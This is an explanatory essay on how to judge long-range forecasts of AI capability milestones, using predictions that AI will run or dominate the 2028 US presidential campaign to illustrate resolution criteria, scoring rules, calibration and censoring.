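# How to evaluate long-range forecasts of AI capability milestones

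## What does a long-range AI forecast claim, and what reasoning lies behind it?

A forecast of an AI milestone gives a date by which AI will be able to do something, or will have taken it over from people. The milestone can be a single event, such as a computer proving a famous theorem, or a level of ability, such as doing office work as well as a good professional. The forecast range is the time between making the forecast and its due date, and in a long-range forecast it is about ten years or more. Shorter forecasts raise much the same problems, because AI changes a great deal within four or five years.

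American presidential elections are a convenient example because their dates are fixed and most people know roughly what a campaign does. In early 2023, shortly before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk about the race among AI companies to release new systems to the public. According to the transcript on The Singju Post, Raskin said that "2024 will be the last human election". He immediately explained that people would still run for office, as figureheads, but "whoever has the greater compute power will win" ("compute" is the field's word for computing power).

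On 24 March 2023 the pair and the historian Yuval Noah Harari made a milder claim in a guest essay for The New York Times. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, wrote that by 2028 the presidential race "might no longer be run by humans". Boys Who Cried AI's *Yuval Noah Harari*, an entry in an online register of AI predictions, quotes Harari as saying in 2024 that it was "quite likely" that in the 2028 election "AIs will already play a bigger role than humans", and credits the words to The Guardian. This prediction is more confident than the essay's but claims less, because AIs could play a bigger role than humans in a race that humans still run.

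All three men meant to warn as well as to predict. In the essay they asked world leaders to buy time and described the harm that would follow from "business as usual". The forecast can therefore be read as a conditional one, in which machines may run the 2028 race unless governments act. But Mollman (2023), reporting on the essay for Fortune in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, noted that it offered no specific ideas on regulation or legislation, so nobody can tell which laws would count as acting. If humans do run the 2028 campaign, the essay gives no way to decide between a sympathetic reader who credits the warning and a critic who calls the forecast wrong.

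### What the predictions assume

A task is feasible for AI if an AI system could do it once someone set the system up to do so, whereas adoption means that people or organisations do use AI for the task, to a stated extent. A claim about who wins elections, or who plays the bigger role in them, is a claim about adoption, even if much of the argument for it is about feasibility.

Harris and Raskin did not set out their argument in steps, but one can reconstruct it from the talk:

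1. Politics runs on language. Laws, nation states and friendships all depend on it, so a machine that handles language well enough has the means to do political work. (Feasibility)
2. AI is mastering language. Since 2017 researchers have been able to treat text, images and sound as the same kind of data, so that an advance in one area helps in all the others. (Feasibility)
3. Machine persuasion scales cheaply. One system can write the messages, make the images and audio, test versions on the whole population and run bots that befriend voters over several years. (Feasibility)
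4. More computing power buys better persuasion. Raskin's model is AlphaGo, the program that became better than any human at the board game Go by playing against itself. In his imagined "AlphaPersuade", two AIs would each try to get the other to speak well of a secret topic, again and again, until they surpassed every human persuader. (Feasibility)
5. Campaigns adopt what wins. Harris and Raskin treat it as a general rule that a technology which confers power starts a race. (Adoption)

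From this they conclude that the side with more computing power wins. Harari arrives at his "bigger role" by a similar route, which one can piece together from several essays and interviews:

1. Democracy is a conversation, and people converse in language. (Feasibility)
2. AI is overtaking people at stories and arguments. In October 2024, in a public conversation in the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*, he put AI's cultural products ahead of most humans' "in many cases". He argued at Davos in January 2026, according to Boston Global Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026* (2026), that AI with this skill could reshape the shared language on which institutions depend. (Feasibility)
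3. AI can turn out political material in bulk. Econlib quotes an essay of April 2023 in which he asked readers to picture tools mass-producing political content and fake news for the 2024 race. (Feasibility)
4. AI is an agent and not a tool. The owner of a printing press decides what to print, whereas an AI can make that choice itself. (Feasibility, together with a decision about whose work counts as whose)
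5. People are putting AI inside institutions that already have power. In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* he compares it to a corporate lawyer, helpless on the savannah and formidable inside the American legal system. (Adoption)

The lawyer comparison makes the 2028 date more plausible. In the same interview, Harari called the AIs of 2024 "idiots" outside their narrow fields and did not expect formidable ones until 2040 or 2050. His election forecast requires only narrow systems in influential jobs.

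Still, nearly everything in both arguments is about feasibility, while the conclusions are about adoption. Only the premise that campaigns adopt what wins connects the two. Fortune (2023) published a scenario that spells out this premise. One party's presidential campaign deploys Clogger, a machine whose sole objective is to change votes. The other party likely has to respond with its own machine, Dogger, and if the campaign managers think such machines work, the contest may come down to Clogger against Dogger. That condition matters because managers act on what they believe about a tool, so a campaign may pass over a machine that would have won it votes, or pay for one that does nothing.

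Raskin's forecast also depends on voters' cooperation. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, told The New York Times that AI shifts attitudes more than traditional advertisements do in a controlled conversation, but that nobody has yet solved "the delivery problem" of turning this result into a decisive effect on an election (MIT Political Science, *Adam Berinsky quoted in editorial by Thomas B. Edsall*). Researchers supply the voters in an experiment, whereas a campaign must get millions of people to start talking to its bot and keep talking. Raskin's prediction of long friendships between bots and voters simply assumes that this will happen. He also gave those friendships six years from early 2023 to work, a period that ends after the 2028 election.

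In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They report a large survey of AI researchers whose middle estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also depends on economic deployment. These estimates are 69 years apart, though news coverage might well treat the two milestones as the same.

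Each argument also has a weak step. Harris and Raskin's is the step from computing power to victory. If both sides can rent comparable models, their efforts may largely cancel out, and the candidates, the economy and the money would decide the election as before. The Connector's *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, a hostile response to the talk from spring 2023, makes the related criticism that Harris and Raskin dwell on the power of tools and platforms and overlook that of states and corporations. Harari's argument depends heavily on counting AI as an agent. If a campaign director sets the goal and approves the budget, then leaves the wording and targeting to software, the software makes thousands of small decisions and the director makes a few large ones, so which of them has the "bigger role" depends partly on how one counts.

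### Where the date comes from

These premises don't specify when the change will happen, so someone could accept them all and expect it in 2028 or in 2060. To get a date, a forecaster must also judge how fast progress will be, and AI forecasters use four kinds of reasoning to do this.

The most common form of reasoning is to extend a trend from a series of past measurements. Harris and Raskin did this with theory of mind, the ability to model what someone else is thinking. They placed AI at the level of a four-year-old in 2020 and almost a nine-year-old by November 2022. Raskin allowed that progress "might tap out". Even if it doesn't, extending the trend gives only a future test score, and someone still has to judge which score would be enough to run a campaign.

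Another approach is to ask experts and combine their answers. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Such results are easy to misquote. Harris and Raskin told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. The Connector objected that only about a fifth of the 738 respondents to the underlying survey had answered that question.

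Forecasting by comparison with a past technology assumes that AI will move at a similar pace, so the choice of precedent can change the forecast by decades. Harari, answering people who thought that ChatGPT had changed little in two years, imagined Londoners in 1832 dismissing the railway two years after the first commercial line opened, although within 20 or 50 years it had changed everything. That pace doesn't fit his own date, because 20 to 50 years from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is 2042 to 2072. Social media would be a faster precedent. The Fulcrum reports that Facebook reached 100 million users in the summer of 2008, and that some journalists think Barack Obama's innovative use of such sites helped him win the White House that year. About three years before the 2028 election, the same outlet judged that no candidate had yet done anything comparable with AI.

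Finally, a forecaster can tell a causal story, in which each development brings about the next. In the campaign arguments, for example, command of language leads to persuasion, persuasion wins votes, and the losing side copies the winner. A good story explains why something should happen, which a trend line alone cannot do. But each added step is one more that could fail, even though the added detail makes the story more convincing. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. The outcome itself may be more likely than that, since it could also come about in another way.

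Sarma and colleagues divide the four methods more finely, separating prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, from expert surveys, and models of computing power from plain trend extrapolation. In practice the methods overlap. An expert who answers a survey has presumably also looked at the trends and thought about precedents, so agreement between a survey and a trend line is weaker confirmation than it looks.

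### A forecast as a spread of probability

The reasoning behind a forecast rarely justifies naming a single year. A probability distribution over dates is more informative. It gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone will have been reached by then. This probability cannot fall from one year to the next, and it may level off below 100% because the milestone may never be reached.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected a forecast of this sort in April and May 2026 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has many definitions, and the Institute used a demanding one. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance,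 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Because the definition covers capability and cost but doesn't require adoption, AI could meet it before any employer had replaced a worker.

The panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this does happen, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, but their 50% date was slightly earlier, 2047.

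The experts' dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. To get the overall probability for a given year, one multiplies the conditional figure by 0.8:

| By | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The products are approximate, because the expert who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the other. They are still accurate enough to show why a headline such as "Experts expect AGI in 2050" is misleading. On these figures, there is about a 60% chance that 2050 will pass without a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists. The overall probability does not reach 50% until around 2057 or 2058, assuming it rises linearly between the values for 2050 and 2065.

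The headline date also doesn't show how wide the forecast is. Five outcomes each have a probability of roughly one in five: AGI by 2039, from then to 2050, from 2050 to 2065, from 2065 to 2100, and no AGI by 2100. The chance that it arrives in 2050 itself is between one and two percent. A student choosing a career based on "2050" might feel safe for most of a working life, and would want to know about the one-in-five chance by 2039. The forecast date is also when the panellists agree that AGI exists, which might be some years after the system appears. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planners to use AGI forecasts to work out scenarios, not as point estimates.

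Neither campaign prediction gives a full probability distribution over dates. "Quite likely" is a loose probability for one date and leaves out the years after it. For presidential elections, the full distribution would rise in steps, one every four years. Two people could both put the chance of AI playing the bigger role by 2028 at 15% and still disagree about later elections. Someone who doubts only that campaigns will move quickly might say 70% by 2036, while someone who doubts that voters will ever listen to a machine might say 20%.

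## Is the forecast stated precisely enough to be judged, and how is it scored?

A probability for 2028 is of little use unless people can agree afterwards whether the milestone arrived. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. Applying those rules is called "resolving" the forecast. For an AI milestone, the criteria must specify six things. Harari's prediction that AIs will "already play a bigger role than humans" in the 2028 election specifies roughly one of them, the date.

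| What the criteria must fix | What Harari's sentence leaves open |
|---|---|
| The task | Is the "role" writing messages, talking to voters, raising money or planning? Do the algorithms that choose people's news count too? |
| The standard of performance | Does bad work count, such as a million text messages that nobody reads? |
| The human help allowed | If an AI drafts a speech and a person approves it, whose work is it? |
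| The share of cases | Does AI need more than half of the messages, the hours, the money or the decisions, and in one campaign or both? |
| The date | Does the election include the primaries, or only the last few months? |
| The source of the verdict | Who decides, and from which records? |

The register Boys Who Cried AI lists the prediction as open until the election but gives no test for closing it. Few public predictions come with one. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked for lessons in old long-range forecasts and found many as vague as one from 1964, which predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988.

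Writing good criteria takes skill and time. It can seem easier to keep the vague wording and appoint someone to rule on it later. The LEAP survey, for example, leaves the arrival of AGI to a majority vote of its panel. This approach works for almost any forecast, though Open Philanthropy warns that it can be prohibitively expensive. Forecasters must also predict how the judges will interpret the wording.

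### Milestones that people could recognise

In *Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders asked which events would show that AI had changed politics. They wanted milestones that were meaningful (they would have real consequences), plausible (AI might reach them in the foreseeable future), and observable (people would notice when it did).

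"AI swayed an election" fails the test of observability because nobody can observe how the vote would have gone without the AI. Schneier and Sanders point out that people still argue about why Donald Trump won in 2016, so they are unlikely to trace a surprising result to one particular use of AI. Harari's forecast has the same problem if "role" means influence on the result, but if it means a share of the work, someone could at least try to count that share.

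Schneier and Sanders reject the election of an AI to office as implausible because they expected voters and the legal establishment to refuse a non-human officeholder for a long time. Virtual politicians have nevertheless received votes, for instance in Russia in 2017, and software could imitate a politician's presence in the media. The event's implausibility is a reason to leave it off a list of things to watch for, but a forecast of it can still be tested, because everybody would notice if an AI took office, and a forecaster who thinks it nearly impossible can say 1%.

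They proposed these six milestones instead:

1. A legislature or agency accepts testimony or a comment that an AI wrote and that carries the AI's own name. Without the name the milestone would be trivial, since AI already helps with so much writing.
2. A legislature adopts a novel amendment that an AI wrote. They had in mind small changes that serve a particular interest.
3. An AI's political messages outscore a campaign consultant's recommendations in poll testing, where pollsters try several wordings of a position on an audience.
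4. An AI creates a political party with its own platform, and human candidates win elections for it. A Danish artists' collective tried something similar in 2022 with the Synthetic Party, which collected too few signatures to get on the ballot.
5. An AI makes a profit by itself and contributes to a political campaign.
6. An AI achieves a coordinated policy outcome in several jurisdictions.

In 2023 they thought the milestones on testimony, amendments and messages were nearly within reach and the rest were further off. Judging whether AI has reached any of them since requires the evidence on the 2026 elections.

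Schneier and Sanders concede that most of their milestones are hard to observe. Neither a consultant whose ideas lose to an AI's nor the campaign would want to announce it. People often add small amendments to bills anonymously. Journalists already struggle to identify the humans behind much political money, and an AI donor would be no easier to find. A party with an AI-written platform is the easiest milestone to observe, because registrations and election results are public, but someone would still have to decide how much of the platform the AI had written.

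They try to solve the problem of attribution by requiring success in several jurisdictions. One law can have many causes, whereas the same success in many places at once points more strongly to a common actor. But human lobby groups also push the same bill in many states at once, so the pattern would show that there was a coordinated campaign, but not whether an AI ran it.

The milestones are also less precise than they look. An AI no better than the consultant would still win about half of their head-to-head tests by luck, so it could meet the "outscores" condition in a single test. A usable version would specify the number of tests, the consultants and the margin of victory.

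### Three forecasts from one sentence

Sarma and colleagues advise forecasters to say exactly what they are predicting and to track several abilities rather than a single threshold. They explain that AI's abilities are uneven, so a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be close to general intelligence or far from it, depending on which domains make up the other 20%. AI's ability to do campaign work is also uneven, so one can replace Harari's sentence with several forecasts, such as the three below. In these, "the campaigns" means the official committees of the two major-party nominees.

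1. Voter contact. Between 1 September and election day, 7 November 2028, AI systems hold more than half of the campaigns' two-way conversations with voters by phone, text message and online chat. No person writes or approves the individual replies, and the voter must answer at least twice. An outside auditor counts the conversations from the campaigns' logs.
2. Spending. More than half of the money that the campaigns spend on campaign work in 2028, leaving out advertising slots, travel and events, pays for AI systems. Three accountants, whom the question-writers name in advance, classify the payments in the campaigns' public filings and publish a verdict by June 2029.
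3. Strategic decisions. In at least one campaign, an AI system makes more than half of the decisions on a list of twenty that the question-writers draw up beforehand, such as which states to spend money in and when to attack the opponent. A decision counts if the AI chose the option and staff carried it out unchanged. A panel of political scientists interviews senior staff and rules by the end of 2029.

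The forecasts are listed from easiest to hardest to fulfill. AI could pass the voter contact test through volume alone, because a bot's conversations cost very little. Low prices make the spending test harder to pass, because software that did half of the staff's work at a hundredth of the cost would leave most of the budget with people. The last forecast would come true only if a campaign manager handed the core of the job to AI.

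Suppose that in 2028 bots hold 70% of the conversations, AI systems receive 8% of the money, and human managers make all twenty decisions. The forecast about voter contact is true and the other two are false. An admirer of Harari could say he was right and a critic could say he was wrong, and both would be describing the campaign accurately.

All three versions have weaknesses. Campaigns might refuse to open their logs. A payment to a consulting firm doesn't show whether the firm's staff or its software did the work. Senior staff may also prefer to take credit for good decisions and blame the software for bad ones. A "no" can be especially hard to establish. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the company FutureSearch built an AI system that writes and resolves forecasting questions, and in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) they report particular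 trouble with events that the press would not have covered widely. Everyone would know about an attack on Greenland, but perhaps nobody outside a campaign would know that it had let software choose its target states.

Making a prediction more precise can change its meaning. Harari may have been thinking of the algorithms that select what voters read, and if so, none of the three forecasts tests his idea. Someone who rewrites a prediction should ask its author whether the new version is fair, preferably before the outcome is known.

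### When the criteria stop working

Even good criteria can fail between the forecast and its due date. In late 2024 the website AI Digest opened a survey on AI progress in 2025. Some of its questions relied on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for rating the dangers of its own models. The 2023 version rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas of risk, including persuasion. The survey asked whether OpenAI would report a model with a "high" score on persuasion, before safeguards, by 31 December 2025.

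This question named a company, a published scale and a date, which is far more detail than most AI forecasts give. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reports that the median respondent put the chance at 40%. On Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people post probability forecasts, 11 forecasters put the chance at 52% for the same question (*Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI*, 2024).

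On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company decided that persuasion did not fit this definition and dropped the category. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as investigating misuse and restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

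The final entry for the survey question is therefore "N/A (Category removed)". A stricter reader could have answered "no", because the question asked whether OpenAI would report a high score and OpenAI reported none. On Metaculus, *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025* was still unresolved in July 2026, half a year after the scheduled date, and still showed a 15% chance.

The same revision split the model autonomy category into several parts and abolished the "low" and "medium" levels. Metaculus' *OpenAI flags medium AI model autonomy risk by 2025*, which asked for a score of at least medium, still resolved "yes". A question like this can resolve "yes" as soon as a model reaches the level, but it can resolve "no" only if the rating system remains in use until the due date. When an organisation abandons a measure before then, the record therefore tends to lose more "no" answers than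 "yes" answers.

This can make forecasters look worse than they were. According to Epoch AI, the median forecasts for the survey's other three risk questions were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three resolved "yes". Those forecasts add up to about 1.5 expected "yes" answers, compared with three actual ones. If the persuasion question had counted as a "no", the expected number would have been about two, still compared with three actual ones, so the miss would have been smaller. Four questions are too few to prove anything about the forecasters.

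A question-writer can prepare for such changes. The persuasion question could have included OpenAI's 2023 definition of "high", named an outside evaluator to apply it if OpenAI stopped doing so, and stated whether the question would resolve "no" or be cancelled if OpenAI said nothing. Cancelled questions are common. Bosse and colleagues put the historical rate on Metaculus at about 8%. They also had an expert check 100 questions from their own system, all due within about three months, and the expert cancelled three. One failed because a US government shutdown stopped data collection, and the other two because their sources did not publish the figures. Such problems have far more time to arise over ten years.

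A measure can also change while keeping its name, which is harder to notice. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared two versions of the task time horizon used by the evaluation group METR. This measure is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. For the seven systems with scores on both versions, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Two systems whose time horizons differ by a factor of 16 on the old version would therefore differ by a factor of about 28 on the new one. This estimate is rough because it is based on only seven systems, and the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 47. Still, a forecast that AI will reach a certain time horizon by 2030 could come true on one version and fail on the other.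 Costa concludes that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measuring system, and that its criteria should name that version.

### Scoring a probability

Once a forecast has resolved, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. A forecast that gave an event a 70% chance isn't simply wrong if the event doesn't happen, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time.

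The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The logarithmic score, as used here, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both, although some websites reverse the sign of the logarithmic score.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't happen |
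|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The two rules differ most in how they treat near-certainty. If a forecaster says 99% instead of 90% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score rises from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic score doubles from 2.30 to 4.61. At 100%, the Brier score is 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite. The logarithmic score is suitable when someone might bet everything on a forecast. It can be too harsh for a casual comparison of forecasters, because a single careless 100% that turns out wrong makes a forecaster's average score infinite, however good the rest of the record is.

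Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. Someone who believes in a 70% chance and says 70% expects a Brier score of 0.21. Saying 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25, and saying 100% worsens it to 0.30. A rule that uses the absolute difference between probability and outcome, without squaring it, is not proper. Under that rule, the same forecaster expects 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so exaggerating improves the expected score. Open Philanthropy found that some long-range forecasting studies had used scoring rules that did not reliably reward honesty.

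If Harari's "quite likely" means 75%, his Brier score in the imagined 2028 campaign is 0.06 on the forecast about voter contact and 0.56 on each of the other two. Reading his sentence differently can make his score about nine times worse, so the choice of criteria matters more here than the choice of scoring rule.

A single score is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Bosse and colleagues note that it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated forecast of 70% from a poorly calibrated 60%. If the true chance is 70%, the better forecaster's average advantage in Brier score is only 0.01 per question, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It therefore takes about 340 independent questions for the advantage to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously.

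### Calibration, telling cases apart, and baselines

With enough questions, evaluators can measure calibration and refinement separately. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match the frequency of events, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Refinement is the ability to give high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that don't. A forecaster can have the first skill without the second. If 30% of the events on a list happen, someone who gives every event a 30% probability is perfectly calibrated but hasn't told anybody which events to expect.

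Bosse and colleagues split the Brier score accordingly, after sorting the forecasts into ten groups by probability:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability in each group and the share of its events that happened. Refinement is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share for the whole list. Uncertainty is *b* × (1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of all the events that happened, so it depends only on the list.

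One study tested several language models on up to 1,499 questions due in late 2025. About 29% resolved "yes", so the uncertainty term was 0.207. GPT-5 had a calibration error of 0.018 and a refinement of 0.076, which gives a Brier score of 0.149 (0.207 + 0.018 − 0.076). The smaller GPT-5 Mini would rank above GPT-5 on calibration alone, with an error of 0.015, but its refinement was only 0.067 and its Brier score was worse, at 0.155.

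Even a full Brier score means little without a baseline, the score of some simple method on the same questions. Always saying 50% gives 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives 0.33 on average. Metaculus used both figures to defend its record on AI. Its community had scored 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions, and a critic had called such results close to chance. Metaculus staff replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse than 0.207 on any question with a real probability between 30% and 70%.

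The Metaculus community's score of 0.207 on the AI questions is better than chance, but chance is a weak baseline. Bosse and colleagues report that about 30% of all yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "yes". If the AI questions followed the same pattern, answering 30% to every one would have scored 0.21, which is barely worse than the community's score. The platform's own weighted forecast, which gives more influence to people with good records, scored 0.182 and looks more like skill.

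A sensible baseline for a forecast of AI progress is often a straight-line extension of the existing trend or a quick poll of educated non-specialists. Someone has to record this baseline when the experts make their forecasts. Open Philanthropy found that past long-range exercises had rarely recorded one, so nobody can now tell how much the experts' effort added.

### Scoring a forecast of a date

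A forecast of a date is a distribution rather than a single probability. An evaluator can score it by splitting it into yes-or-no questions, one for each year (has the milestone arrived by 2028, by 2029, and so on?), and averaging the scores. Metaculus scores its questions about dates and quantities with a continuous version of this method, called the continuous ranked probability score. The baseline is a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the whole range.

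The table applies this to one milestone, AI playing the bigger role in a presidential election, once that milestone has proper criteria. Three forecasters state the probability that it will have happened by 2028, 2032 and 2036. The optimist says 75%, 85% and 90%. The gradualist, who expects slow adoption, says 15%, 45% and 70%. The sceptic, who expects voters to ignore machines, says 15%, 18% and 20%. The figures in the table are Brier scores averaged over the three elections.

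| Forecaster | First happens in 2028 | First happens in 2032 | First happens in 2036 | Hasn't happened by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Gradualist | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Sceptic | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

If the milestone arrives in 2032, judging the forecasts on 2028 alone would make the optimist wrong and the sceptic right. Averaging the scores over three elections gives the optimist, who was one election too early, a better score than the sceptic, who missed the change altogether. The table also shows that early evidence is limited, because the gradualist and the sceptic both said 15% for 2028, so that year's result can't show which of them forecasts better.

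### Milestones that have not arrived yet

Most long-range forecasts have not come due, and the gap this leaves in the record is called censoring. It hides optimists' mistakes for longer than sceptics'. If AI plays the bigger role in 2028, that also settles the questions for 2032 and 2036, because something that has happened by 2028 has also happened by those later dates. The sceptic's 20% for 2036 then scores badly eight years before its date. If AI doesn't play the bigger role in 2028, the optimist's 90% for 2036 can't be counted against him until 2036.

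The effect on a long list of milestones can be large. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of 100 milestones is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, so the median forecast for each is ten years away. If the forecaster is exactly right about the odds, about 25 milestones will have arrived after five years, all of them before their median dates. A journalist who lists the milestones reached so far can truthfully write that every one arrived earlier than its median forecast, and readers will conclude that the forecaster was much too cautious.

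A fair test covers every milestone on the list, including the 75 that have not arrived. It adds up the probabilities the forecaster gave for arrival by today and compares the sum with the number of milestones that have arrived. The forecaster gave each of the 100 milestones a 25% chance of arriving within five years, which implies 25 arrivals, and 25 arrived. If only ten had arrived, the forecaster would have been too optimistic, even though all ten would still have come before the forecaster's median dates.

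Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have a similar problem while they are open. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve "yes" on any day before then, but usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Before the deadline, most of the resolved questions are therefore ones where the event happened. An evaluator can avoid this bias by scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed, even if others have already resolved "yes".

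These corrections work only if someone recorded all the forecasts at the start. A list compiled afterwards will contain mostly milestones that AI has reached, since unreached milestones seldom make the news.

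## What would AI have to be able to do to take over political campaigning?

Resolution criteria define what would count as AI playing the bigger role in a campaign, but they don't show how likely that is. Campaigning consists of many jobs that call for different abilities, so it is easier to judge the likelihood one job at a time.

The chapter on campaigning in Cleveland State University's *State Elections & Campaigning* lists the usual senior staff: a manager and directors of finance, communications, field work, political relations and data. Volunteers knock on doors, and outside consultants run polls, mailings and advertising. The Leadership Institute's *Who's Who on a Campaign* calls the manager the "CEO", though on a small campaign the same person may also raise the money and talk to the press. The table regroups this work into ten jobs. A short test here means one that takes a few weeks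 at most and doesn't need an election.

| Job | Main abilities it assumes | Could a short test detect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and polling | Accurate analysis of text and numbers | Yes, by comparison with professionals' work on the same race |
| Writing and testing messages | Persuasion in writing | Yes, by showing messages to random groups of voters |
| Advertising | Persuasion, and skill in choosing audiences | Yes for single advertisements, only partly for a whole advertising plan |
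| Two-way contact with voters | Persuasion in conversation, and enough trust that people keep talking | Yes for persuasion, only partly for trust |
| Fundraising | Persuasion for small gifts, trust for large ones | Yes for small gifts, because the money arrives within days |
| Volunteer organising | Trust, physical presence, weeks of unsupervised work | Only partly |
| Budget and strategy | Judgement with slow and noisy feedback, months of unsupervised work | No |
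| Crisis response | Quick judgement from poor information | Partly, in drills |
| Legal compliance | A very low rate of error | Yes for common errors, no for rare ones |
| The candidate's appearances and decisions | Physical presence, trust, eligibility for office | Yes for a speech or an answer, no for trust in a future president |

Researchers have published most about the campaign jobs that are easy to test. The best example is persuasion, which an experimenter can measure in an afternoon. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading AI models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. Nobody can test strategy that quickly, so a reader who relies on published results may overestimate how much of a campaign AI can run.

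Campaign strategy is hard to test because elections are rare and a candidate with a good plan can still lose because of a bad economy. If an AI strategist raised a candidate's chance of winning an even race from 50% to 55%, it would take about 400 such races for the improvement to reach twice its standard error. The United States holds one presidential election every four years. Human strategists learn from the same poor feedback, and the National Democratic Institute recommends that campaign managers have experience of two or three election cycles. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla et al., 2025) cites research showing that political practitioners are poor at predicting which messages persuade the public. AI might therefore match human strategists at a fairly modest level of skill, without anyone being able to prove it.

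A strategist must also work reliably for months. If an AI has a 1% chance each day of making a serious mistake that nobody corrects, a one-day test would almost always miss the problem, but the AI would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 days without such a mistake.

Trust and physical presence also limit AI. In *Just Wait Until Trump Is a Chatbot*, Sanders and Schneier (2023) estimated that a canvasser might need to try 50 homes over two hours to find one voter willing to talk. A chatbot could hold thousands of conversations in that time, but only with people who had agreed to chat. Much organising also depends on supporters asking people they know to vote, donate or volunteer, which campaigners call relational organising. In *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out that AI can draft these messages, but if one person's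 AI assistant merely contacts another's, no human notices the message and it doesn't change any votes.

AI can even take over some of a candidate's appearances. Schneier and Sanders describe how Takahiro Anno, an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo in 2024, used an AI avatar to answer 8,600 questions during a 17-day livestream. That is about one every three minutes, day and night, which no human candidate could manage. Anno came fifth of 56 candidates. The avatar greatly extended his reach, but voters were still deciding whether to elect Anno.

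### Four readings of "take over"

People who say that AI will take over campaigning may mean any of four things:

1. AI helps the staff. It drafts, summarises and suggests, and people check the results. AI needs only to be useful often enough to repay the checking.
2. AI does most of the work. It writes most of the messages and holds most of the conversations, and people don't check each one. This requires reliability as well as skill, and somebody must still do the physical work.
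3. AI makes the main decisions. It chooses the message, the target states and the budget, and the staff carry out its choices. This requires judgement, and managers willing to give up control.
4. The campaign needs no humans. AI also handles the volunteers, the legal responsibility and the candidate's part. In a presidential race this is impossible under present law, because the Constitution requires the president to be a natural-born citizen.

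AI already helps campaign staff. In a survey that the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections reports in *How Tech, Money and Culture Are Shaping the Future of Politics*, 59% of political consultants used AI for work at least a few times a week. A forecaster can learn little from this about the stronger readings of "take over", since a consultant who asks a chatbot for slogans twice a week might well count.

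The predictions about 2028 rely on different meanings of "take over." Harari's "bigger role" could mean either that AI does most of the work or that it makes the main decisions. The essay's suggestion that humans might no longer run the race is about who makes the decisions. A campaign with Raskin's figureheads would come close to one without humans.

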